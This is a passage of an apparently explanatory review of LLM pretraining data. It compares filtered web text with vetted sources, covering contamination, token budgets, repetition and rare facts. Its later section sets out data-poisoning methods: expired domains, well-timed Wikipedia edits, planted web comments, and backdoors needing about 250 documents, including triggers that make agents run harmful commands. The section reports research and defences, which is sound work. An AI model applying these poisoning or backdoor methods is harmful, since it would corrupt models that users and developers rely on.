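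The gains came with weaker performance on broader abilities. Models trained on pages selected for their resemblance to 39 other tests still equalled or beat DCLM-Baseline on the original ten, so the method must do more than prepare a model for particular questions.

Ordinary quality filters can favour exam material by accident. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) at the French research institute Inria hid 35 exam questions with answers among almost 100,000 web pages and had four filters rank everything. DCLM's filter put all the hidden questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in its top 5 percent. If exam questions have leaked onto the web, a developer who keeps only the top 5 percent makes them about 20 times as common in the training text. The FineWeb-Edu filter also ranked the questions highly.

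Test questions do leak into training data. Godey and colleagues found 24 percent of MMLU's questions word for word in the training text of Olmo 2, which includes DCLM-Baseline, compared with 1 percent for the first Olmo model. Some matches are coincidental, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could come from many sources other than MMLU.

But leaked answers do not seem to explain DCLM-Baseline's success. When Li and colleagues removed the overlaps with test questions that they could detect and trained a new model, it scored slightly higher on MMLU than the original, 52.7 percent compared with 51.8. Training on exam-like text in general could still be part of the explanation. Godey and colleagues deliberately trained some of their models on test questions, and one of these models also gained 17 points on a healthcare exam they had kept out of the training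 data.

A test can also favour web text because of where its passages come from. HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the likeliest ending for a passage, appears in nearly all of these comparisons. It takes many of its passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and the rest from video captions. Godey and colleagues found that models with high HellaSwag scores did much better on the WikiHow passages than on the captions. They could not tell whether those models had seen the guides in training or were better at that kind of text.

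### Selecting for good writing

Godey and colleagues wanted to filter web pages without specialising a model in exams. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rate the quality of 500,000 English and French pages as low, medium or high, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. They then trained a smaller model to imitate these ratings and score the remaining pages. The team used the scored pages to train the Gaperon family of models.

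Their test scores were disappointing. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68.1 percent on six English tests, against 77.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2. On MMLU alone, it scored 52.0 percent and Olmo 2 scored 62.8 percent.

The team then compared the models' writing by cutting documents off partway and having each model continue them. They used another language model to choose the best continuation and grade its grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style. This judge clearly preferred Gaperon on French financial news and book summaries. It also rated Gaperon above Olmo 2 and Llama 3.1 on abstracts of recent research papers, although both had beaten Gaperon on science exams.

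It is hard to say how much of this comes from the filter. Gaperon trained on 4 trillion tokens, split between English, French and code, while Olmo 2 trained on 5 trillion. The Gaperon team also included FineWeb-Edu in its mix and made some unusual engineering choices, though it doubts that those choices mattered much. In an early trial with small models, the top tenth of pages by the team's own filter gave about the same test scores as FineWeb-Edu, which suggests that the filter alone did not cause the later gap. The filter's criteria included accuracy but the judge's did not, so the experiment also does not show whether Gaperon's statements are more often true.

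### Mathematics as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that web pages about mathematics greatly improved a model's mathematical reasoning, while arXiv papers did little for it. This is surprising because mathematics ought to favour expert sources, since a proof is either valid or not.

A likely reason is that web pages often explain things at a more basic level than research papers. A paper uses the quadratic formula without comment, whereas a tutorial derives it, works through examples and warns about common mistakes. The usual tests are full of school and university problems, so tutorials are better training material for them. There is also much more tutorial material. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents the training text of an openly released model, lists 137 billion words of mathematical web pages and 11.1 billion words of arXiv papers, many of which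 are from other fields.

General web text is not enough either. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline were relatively weak at mathematics and code, and Li and colleagues attributed this to their focus on language. For their largest training run, they added separate collections of mathematics and code, and raised the share of mathematics to 30 percent near the end. Developers have good reason to seek out mathematical text, but these results favour pages that teach the subject over papers that report research. Selecting pages by topic or style will not catch a wrong step in a worked example. A vetted textbook might teach the subject and contain fewer such errors, but none of these experiments tests textbooks separately.

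### Whether the older results still hold

Newer work has mostly confirmed that filtered web text is a strong base for training. *MiniCPM4* (2025) trained its filter on the same kinds of chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations that DCLM used, along with real educational materials and synthetic textbooks. But the 2024 finding that adding curated sources to good web text hurts results now needs a qualification. Wang and colleagues slightly improved Olmo 3's average scores by replacing a small part of its late training text with Wikipedia articles, but they rewrote the articles first.

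How strict a filter should be also depends on the size of the training run. The Apple researchers found that models trained with about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations did best on the top 3 percent of pages, and they put the best share at 30 percent for runs a thousand times larger.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, arguing that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on the sample and on each version, often repeating the text many times. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. For models with about 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five. Strict filtering was a disadvantage in this comparison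 because it left little text to repeat, only about 14 million tokens in the case of DCLM's filter. But the larger models could also make use of very poor text, and some improved even when the researchers added web pages with their words in random order.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for DataComp-LM's full 240-trillion-token crawl, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb-style filtering at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, so they expect filters to remain important when computing power is limited. But if the projection is right, it counts against a strict vetted-only design, which discards far more text than any of these filters.

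### What the scores leave out

Mohri and colleagues judged their models mainly by how well they predicted other text, and most of the older comparisons used multiple-choice tests. Neither is a good measure of accuracy. In multiple-choice tests, scoring software often counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent and the three wrong ones 25, 23 and 22 percent. It gets full marks, but it would be wrong 70 percent of the time if it picked answers at random according to those probabilities. Some tests of factual knowledge don't offer options, but they usually count only correct answers, so a confident falsehood scores the same as "I don't know".

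The comparisons also leave out deliberate sabotage, and a filter that scores well in them may still miss it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined tools that feed defective material to web crawlers. A standard code-cleaning pipeline kept 93.6 percent of one tool's output, even though the researchers found defects in about two thirds of the output they audited.

A brief study by Mohri and colleagues comes closest to checking basic facts. They took MMLU questions in four subjects and searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer, and most pages did neither.

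| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Contradicting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

In the three science subjects, between 6 and 8 percent of the pages that took a side were wrong. A model that learned the majority view would usually be right, which supports the case for the web. But these are averages, and on a particular question the wrong pages could outnumber the right ones. The researchers also did not test whether vetted sources would have done better, or whether the wrong pages made any model less accurate. They expect false statements to be more harmful than junk text. A large model can learn to tell random words from normal writing, but they expect it would also learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if enough pages said so.

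## What does leaving out the web cost in scale and coverage?

Vetted text is scarce. The encyclopedias, open textbooks, research papers and old library books that a developer can collect freely come to roughly half a trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Training on a small collection repeatedly helps, but only for a few passes. Without the web, a model also has far less chance to learn about minor people and places, everyday practical matters and many of the world's languages. Coverage of foundational facts drops much less, because they take little text to state and vetted sources contain nearly all of them.

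### How much vetted text there is

Two large open collections show how much text developers can gather without asking permission. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, all out of copyright or under an open licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a mainly English collection built from 30 sources of such text.

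An open licence does not mean that anyone checked the content. Common Corpus includes 283 billion tokens of computer code, and the Common Pile includes chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system and automatic transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. The vetted parts are much smaller. The Common Pile's open textbooks and academic books total about 4 billion tokens, roughly as much as English Wikipedia.

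Libraries hold more text. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes from Harvard's library. The table compares these collections with the training budgets of three recent model families, including the budgets reported in *Motif 3* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Text | Tokens | Share of Qwen3's budget |
|---|---|---|
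| English Wikipedia | 3.6 to 9 billion | 0.01–0.03% |
| Open textbooks and academic books (Common Pile) | about 4 billion | 0.01% |
| Open research papers (Common Pile) | about 88 billion | 0.2% |
| Harvard library books | 242 billion | 0.7% |
| Open research papers and theses (Common Corpus) | 281 billion | 0.8% |
| Common Pile, all sources after filtering | about 460 billion | 1.3% |
| Common Corpus, all sources | 2 trillion | 6% |
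| Motif 3 training budget | 12.5 trillion | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4 training budget | more than 32 trillion | about 90% |
| Qwen3 training budget | 36 trillion | 100% |

The Common Pile figures are based on an assumed four bytes of text per token, the ratio in the Common Pile's training mix. Token counts for Wikipedia vary because teams clean the articles and split them into tokens differently. Gottesman and colleagues counted 3.6 billion tokens, and *It's All Training* gives about 9 billion.

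Wikipedia, the open textbooks, the larger set of papers and the Harvard books total about 530 billion tokens, or 1.5 percent of Qwen3's training tokens. That total leaves out all modern books under copyright, but it includes unreviewed preprints and century-old science, which a stricter definition of vetted text might exclude.

Web text is also running short relative to demand. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the web grows roughly linearly while the computing power used for training grows exponentially. Developers therefore want to know how many times a model can usefully train on the same text, whether they use vetted sources or the whole web.

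### How far repetition stretches a collection

The usual guidance on repeating training text comes from experiments that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that in these experiments, four passes through a collection did almost as well as one pass through four times as much fresh text. More passes brought meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains ended at around 40.

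The 2023 team also proposed a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated from experiments. If R\* is 15, four passes count as 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 passes as 10.5 and 40 passes as 14.9, and no amount of repetition can count as more than 16. On that assumption, 530 billion vetted tokens could never be worth more than about 8.5 trillion fresh ones, less than a quarter of Qwen3's token budget.

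In that formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model trained too many times on a small collection starts to memorise its exact wording and gets worse at predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty to the predicted loss. The simplest version is P × R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. The penalty grows with the size of the model and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases.

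Lovelace and colleagues tested both formulas with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing power. The older formula gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. The new one gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and this model predicted unseen text better. The researchers also found that stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's internal numbers small, reduced the penalty by about 70 percent.

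Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 87 and 102 percent of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes in short training runs, and after about ten in long ones. For a collection of fixed size, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

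Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text lost value faster when repeated, so repetition could be a bigger problem for reference works written to a template. New training methods may help a little. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that using their method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

Neither Lovelace's team nor Chai and Xiong tested larger models, but if these results hold for them, a developer could train a model on 530 billion vetted tokens four times and get a little over 2 trillion tokens of useful training. A common rule of thumb is that training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 2 trillion tokens would suit a fairly large model, with roughly 100 billion parameters.

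Most developers train for much longer than the rule requires, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. Langlais and colleagues point out that Alibaba used all 36 trillion tokens even for its 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, about 3,000 times the amount set by the rule. A developer limited to vetted text could build a fairly large model but could not train it for nearly as long.

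Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. The first beat older models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model did better than either on most tests, although it benefited from newer methods as well as more text. For the 2-trillion-token run, the team went through the same mix twice, so the model trained on some sources up to 16 times, and a better-planned mix might have improved its results.

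All of these estimates of repetition's value are based on how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to how well it remembers facts. Plain repetition appears even less effective for remembering facts. Llama learned far fewer facts from repeated training on Wikipedia articles than from training on varied rewrites of them.

### What it costs to buy more

Developers could enlarge a vetted collection by paying for modern books and journals. Most licence terms are confidential, but one settlement offers a rough guide to prices. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. At that price, and at the Harvard collection's average of about 246,000 tokens per volume, a trillion tokens would cost around $12 billion.

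This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic was paying for having downloaded pirated copies. The judge had ruled that the company could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the text. If other courts agree, a vetted book might cost a developer little more than a second-hand copy and the scanning. Paying authors for their work would cost much more. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the writers of pretraining text would cost billions of dollars even at low wages.

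Using web text also carries legal risks. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles, and many sites have since tried to block AI crawlers. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service now restrict the crawling of 45 percent of C4, the older web collection. The restrictions are most common on well-maintained sites, so a developer who relies on free web text may gradually lose access to some of the most reliable pages.

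Free vetted books tend to be old. In the United States in 2024, copyright had expired mainly on books published before 1929. At least 60 percent of the Harvard collection dates from 1820 to 1920. Such books are useful for history and literature but leave out later science, such as the structure of DNA, which scientists worked out in 1953.

### Rare facts

The clearest loss of coverage is in facts that few people write about. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention the relevant person, place or thing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that model size also matters. In one family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose by a similar amount each time the number of parameters grew by the same factor.

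Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined the two effects in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. Software then checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 models of known size, the average score from 0 to 1 roughly followed

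score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of academic works on the topic, which stands in for how often the training text mentions it. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.58 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on rural school dropout, with 32.

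Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need around 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on both. Their formula explains only about 60 percent of the variation. It covers academic references and may not hold for other facts. They also studied existing models rather than varying the training text.

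Leaving out the web makes this problem worse mainly by removing repetition. Rewriting vetted articles can restore the repetition, but only for topics in the collection, as SYNTH's weak results on other topics showed. Text about rare things may also help models make discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that facts which appear only once in training are associated with a greater ability to do so.

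### Languages, regions and subjects

Vetted collections reflect what libraries, governments and publishers have chosen to digitise. Common Corpus has at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages, including about 36 billion in Latin, but only 2.7 billion in Arabic and 2.2 billion in Chinese. Hindi, which hundreds of millions of people speak, has about as many tokens as Yiddish.

These proportions partly reflect the collection's rules. Langlais and colleagues took historical books and newspapers only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, where they could establish copyright status. A developer with partners in India or China could find many more of these. Research papers would still be mostly in English, the language of nearly 85 percent of the documents in Common Corpus's science section.

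Local institutions can supply more vetted text, as they have in Norway. *Common Corpus* lists about 1.6 billion tokens in the two written forms of Norwegian. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of 88 billion tokens built with the help of the national library, newspapers and the public broadcaster. The second figure is somewhat too high for a direct comparison because it includes text in neighbouring languages and some web pages. Still, the gap suggests that much vetted text exists in smaller languages but that developers need agreements with its owners to use it.

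Coverage also varies by subject. One set of about 6 million openly licensed papers in the Common Pile includes 2.4 million on medicine, 136,000 on mathematics and 37,000 on history. The differences reflect which fields publish under open licences more than how much their researchers write. Books would have to fill the gap for a proposal that counts history among its core subjects, and the free ones are mostly old.

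Adding web text reduces gaps of this kind but doesn't close them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, finds persistent failures on specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge even in models trained on web-scale text.

### Recent events

Some vetted sources record changes much faster than others. Wikipedia's editors usually update an article within hours of a major event. Journals publish articles only after peer review, textbooks change only when a new edition comes out, and books enter free libraries only after their copyright expires.

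Any model whose training text ended before Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final will name the wrong champions unless someone supplies the result. Web-trained models have this problem too, because training and testing take months. Motif 3's developers stopped collecting text in March 2026 and published their report in August. A corpus of textbooks would lengthen the delay by the time it takes to publish the books.

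A few foundational facts change. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022, so a school atlas from 2020 now has the wrong name. Such changes are rare enough for developers to handle with a short list of updates, or by letting the model look facts up. News is much harder to cover this way because there is so much of it.

### Practical and local knowledge

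People write on blogs and forums about how to unblock a sink, stop a door squeaking or rescue an oversalted soup, but they rarely write encyclopedia articles about these things. Much the same is true of a town's recycling rules or the regional name for a bread roll.

An experiment by Kandpal and colleagues shows what a model loses without such pages and what it can gain from scholarly text. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens each from different collections. The Common Pile model beat the one trained on FineWeb, a leading filtered web collection, on MMLU and a set of school science questions. It did much worse on three tests of everyday common sense, including one on how to do simple physical tasks.

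The researchers suggest that the Common Pile contains too little relevant text for those tests. One of them, HellaSwag, depends heavily on topics such as hobbies, sports and tutorials, which the collection covers poorly. Of the collection's roughly 460 billion tokens, only about 20 million come from its recipe website and about 60 million from news articles after filtering.

Filtered web text has led to better results in most comparisons of this kind, but here the Common Pile, which is rich in papers and textbooks, did better on academic knowledge. The result on science questions matters for the argument about basic facts, though it comes from one experiment with small models, and the Common Pile is only partly vetted.

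### Whose writing gets in

Filtering text for quality can also favour some groups of writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested a filter like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favours pages that resemble sources such as Wikipedia and books. They ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The filter's scores did not match other measures of quality, including factual accuracy.

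Newer filters may have similar preferences. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the pages' educational scores. They did not look at who had written the pages, but a filter that rewards encyclopedic style will tend to favour people who have learned to write that way.

A vetted corpus goes further than any of these filters by leaving out school newspapers altogether, but its checks are at least supposed to concern accuracy. A model trained on it mainly loses familiarity with how different people write and what they know about their own communities. Facts such as the date of a battle are less affected, because they are the same whoever writes them down.

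### Whether a model needs to see falsehoods

Some researchers argue that a model should be trained on bad text so that it can recognise such text later. The best-known evidence concerns offensive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse.

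The models trained on more 4chan text produced more offensive text at first. But they also represented offensiveness more distinctly internally, which made it easier for the researchers to suppress. After this correction, models trained on some toxic text had a better balance between avoiding offence and keeping their general abilities.

It is uncertain whether the same is true of falsehoods. Offensive language often has a recognisable vocabulary and tone, so a model could learn from examples what insults have in common. But a false date looks exactly like a true one, and however many wrong dates a model had seen, it could identify another only if it had the correct date to compare it with.

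People repeat myths and conspiracy theories in familiar forms, and users ask models about them. A model trained without any mention of the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains might answer questions about it badly. But vetted sources discuss many such claims. A psychology textbook can state the myth, label it false and explain why, which is more useful than many web pages that only repeat it.

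PleIAs' results suggest that a small model can learn to reject misconceptions from text that discusses them carefully. *It's All Training* reports that PleIAs' SYNTH models matched or beat Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When PleIAs removed the written-out reasoning from the training text, the model's score on that test fell by 9 points. The results do not show that every model can do without seeing falsehoods, because the web-trained models that wrote SYNTH had already seen plenty of them.

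### Which losses reach foundational facts

For basic facts, the gap between 530 billion and 36 trillion tokens matters less than its size suggests. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, asked 31 models to complete sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is". Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85 percent or more of the capitals right, including Pythia models trained on only 300 billion tokens. But Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test.

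Extra text may still help with less prominent countries. Fouilhé and colleagues also put a false capital in the prompt and recorded whether each model still gave the one it had learned in training. More than half of the models gave the right answer more often for frequently mentioned countries. Two of the larger Qwen3 models did not show this pattern, perhaps because they had memorized even the obscure capitals from 36 trillion tokens of training text, or because the researchers' estimate of how often people mention each country did not match that text.

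Some foundational facts are rare even on the web. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, tested whether models trained on DCLM-Baseline could give the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. Any chemistry textbook lists all 118. Yet for the two dozen elements mentioned least in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was right only 17 percent of the time.

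The web text did contain the answers. When the Apple team added a small set of extra parameters and updated them only on related documents, accuracy on those elements rose to 83 percent. The ordinary model had apparently overwritten what it learned about them while training on other topics.

More repetition might also solve the problem. Stating each element's atomic number in a thousand different 20-token sentences would take about 2.4 million tokens, a negligible amount in any training run. Developers could take the numbers from a vetted table whether or not the rest of their text came from the web.

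The shortage of text in many languages is harder to fix. A model can learn the boiling point of water from an English textbook, but it must also know Hindi well enough to understand a question about it in Hindi and answer clearly. Common Corpus contains less than half a billion tokens of Hindi. For many languages, a developer who gives up the web would first have to find enough text to teach the model the language.

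## How is training data poisoned, and how much poison does it take?

To poison a model, an attacker must get planted text into a training collection, and that text must change the model in a way that lasts through the rest of its training. Researchers have found several cheap ways to plant the text. The amount needed depends on the attacker's aim. About 250 documents were enough to plant a simple hidden response in models of very different sizes. Planted opinions took more documents and mostly faded in later training, at least in small models. Damage to a model's general quality depends on what share of the collection is bad.

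### Three aims

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a rare string of characters. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Researchers often use gibberish as the hidden response in experiments because it is easy to measure, but an attacker might prefer to make the model leak a secret or answer a dangerous question.

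Other attackers simply want to make a model worse. They might feed crawlers faulty code, hoping that models trained on it will write faulty code for all their users.

Belief manipulation makes a model favour a false or slanted claim without any trigger. A company might want chatbots to recommend its printers, and a government might want them to repeat its account of a war. This aim matters most for foundational facts, since a model poisoned with a false date would give that date to anyone who asked.

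### Lapsed web addresses and well-timed edits

Some large collections are only lists of web addresses, so each developer has to download the content separately. Image collections often work this way, because sharing billions of pictures is expensive and may infringe copyright. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the content at an address can change after the list is published. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can then buy the name and put something else at the old address. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either of two collections with more than 400 million images each.

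The team bought some expired domain names, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads of the collections that it could have poisoned. To simulate an attack, it also replaced 1,000 of 400 million pictures on its own computers and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60 percent of the time.

Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it copies, so that text does not change if a domain name later expires. A new owner of the domain could still affect pages that the crawler has not yet collected.

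People who publish lists of web addresses can add a digital fingerprint for each item, so that downloaders can reject anything that has changed. Several collections adopted this defence after the team proposed it, but it also excludes items whose changes are harmless. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals exactly.

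Attackers can also poison Wikipedia data by timing their edits. Developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, and at the time of the study its operators copied the English edition twice a month on a predictable schedule. Editors undid about half of all vandalism within five minutes, but around a third of reversals took more than an hour. A false statement added just before the software reaches an article can therefore remain in the copy, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

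Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records, without changing any articles, that an attacker could have altered 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia in one of these copies. The estimate assumes that the attacker makes one malicious edit to every article and that 6.5 percent of those edits are still in place when the software copies the page. The researchers acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would prevent an attack on that scale. A smaller attack is more plausible, since at the same success rate about 3,850 edits would leave 250 altered articles. Smaller editions of Wikipedia were often easier to poison. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher success rate than English, and the highest was 25.3 percent.

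Wikipedia could make its schedule harder to predict by copying articles in random order. It could also hold each copy for a day before releasing it. The team estimates that this would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. Neither change would stop a false statement that editors fail to notice.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of most training collections, so an attacker might try the rest of the web instead. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in training data. They multiplied three probabilities:

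0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

The first is the chance that a page has comments. The team found them on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To measure the second, it replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted ones, so nothing went onto the live web. Software that extracts the main text kept the planted comment 71.9 percent of the time.

The third is the chance that the page passes Olmo 3's filters. Basic rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8 percent of the pages. The English-language filters kept 40.4 percent of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1 percent of what remained, so 5.5 percent of the original pages passed all the filters.

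By this estimate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into training data. The real number is probably higher, because the first stage counts pages that display comments, and many don't let strangers post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23 percent had a form that worked without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, 250 comments would take roughly 800,000 attempts, and more if moderators deleted some. Graf and colleagues put the number between 100,000 and a million pages and consider posting on that many feasible with automation.

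One test comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page still passed the quality filter with about 300 times the minimum score. The filter scores whole pages, and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Having a language model reword comments over several rounds, with feedback on earlier attempts, did not make them significantly more likely to survive.

The team found no way to poison Common Crawl through advertisements. It examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl's pages, and none contained text from advertisers, because advertisements load only after the crawler saves the page.

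Developers could strip comments from pages before training, but they would lose some of the informal explanations that seem to make web text good training material.

### Which effects survive later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This later training could undo the effects of poisoned pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether it does, using models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn it into a chatbot.

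Three of the four planted effects survived. One backdoor made models produce gibberish after the trigger, for up to 100 percent of prompts, while their other answers looked normal. Another made them repeat their prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. For the third effect, belief manipulation, the team planted 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts, and the finished chatbots favoured the planted side on new questions. For example, one chatbot stated that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

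The fourth effect, a backdoor meant to make models obey harmful requests, did not measurably survive. Its trigger still affected the answers, but tended to make them incoherent rather than dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also tested lower doses, but only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked when 0.001 percent of the tokens were poisoned. This result doesn't show whether a planted belief would survive at the same rate.

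An attacker probably could not poison 0.1 percent of a modern collection. For Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, that would take 36 billion poisoned tokens, at least four times the length of English Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues argued that Wikipedia alone could supply enough. They multiplied the 6.5 percent estimate by Wikipedia's 4.3 percent share of an older Olmo collection and got just under 0.3 percent. But they counted every word of an altered article as poison, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04 percent of the Olmo 3 mix, for which the same calculation gives less than 0.003 percent.

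### Why a count is more worrying than a percentage

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for at least one kind of backdoor, attackers need about the same number of poisoned samples however large the training collection is. If they needed a fixed percentage instead, they would have to plant more text as collections grew, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

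The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models in all and measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises when text becomes harder to predict and rises sharply when a model starts writing gibberish.

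The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

The table compares this result with what an attacker would need if the smallest model's percentage applied to every model. The last row extends both rules far beyond anything the team tested.

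| Training run | Training tokens | Poisoned documents at a fixed 0.0035% | Poisoned documents at a fixed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | about 5,400 | 250 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | about 750,000 | 250 |

One person could write 250 web pages, but 750,000 would take an organised campaign. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training set grows, adding clean text offers no protection. A filter that catches 99 percent of poison would also fail against an attacker who plants 25,000 documents, because 250 would get through.

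Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text they are trained on. The trigger probably helps too, because ordinary documents rarely if ever contain it, so clean text does not teach the model to follow it with something else. A planted belief lacks this advantage because ordinary pages on the same subject contradict it.

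The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two other tests, both using triggers. In one, the team continued pretraining an existing model until it switched from English to German after the trigger. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. In the other, the team planted a backdoor during the later training of existing chatbots.

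More complicated behaviours seem to need much more than 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied software agents, which are models that run commands on a computer. They put 2,500 poisoned documents into 100 billion tokens of pretraining data, meant to make the agent run a harmful command when a prompt contained a trigger. After further training on clean data, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts with the trigger, even with 32 tries at each. Using 200 times as much poison in a matching run raised this to 20 percent.

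At that higher dose, a trigger made of ordinary text worked far better than a rare string, and the rate reached 92.7 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for a model with 600 million parameters. In these experiments, larger models were easier to poison, although each model had the same number of training tokens and the same amount of poison.

### How far planted comments shift a model's preferences

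Graf and colleagues also tested whether text of the kind they had planted in comments would change what a model favours. They tried to make models prefer Citroën to Renault, Boeing to Airbus and Pfizer to Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with slanted answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave the slanted answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Models without poison scored between 51 and 57 percent.

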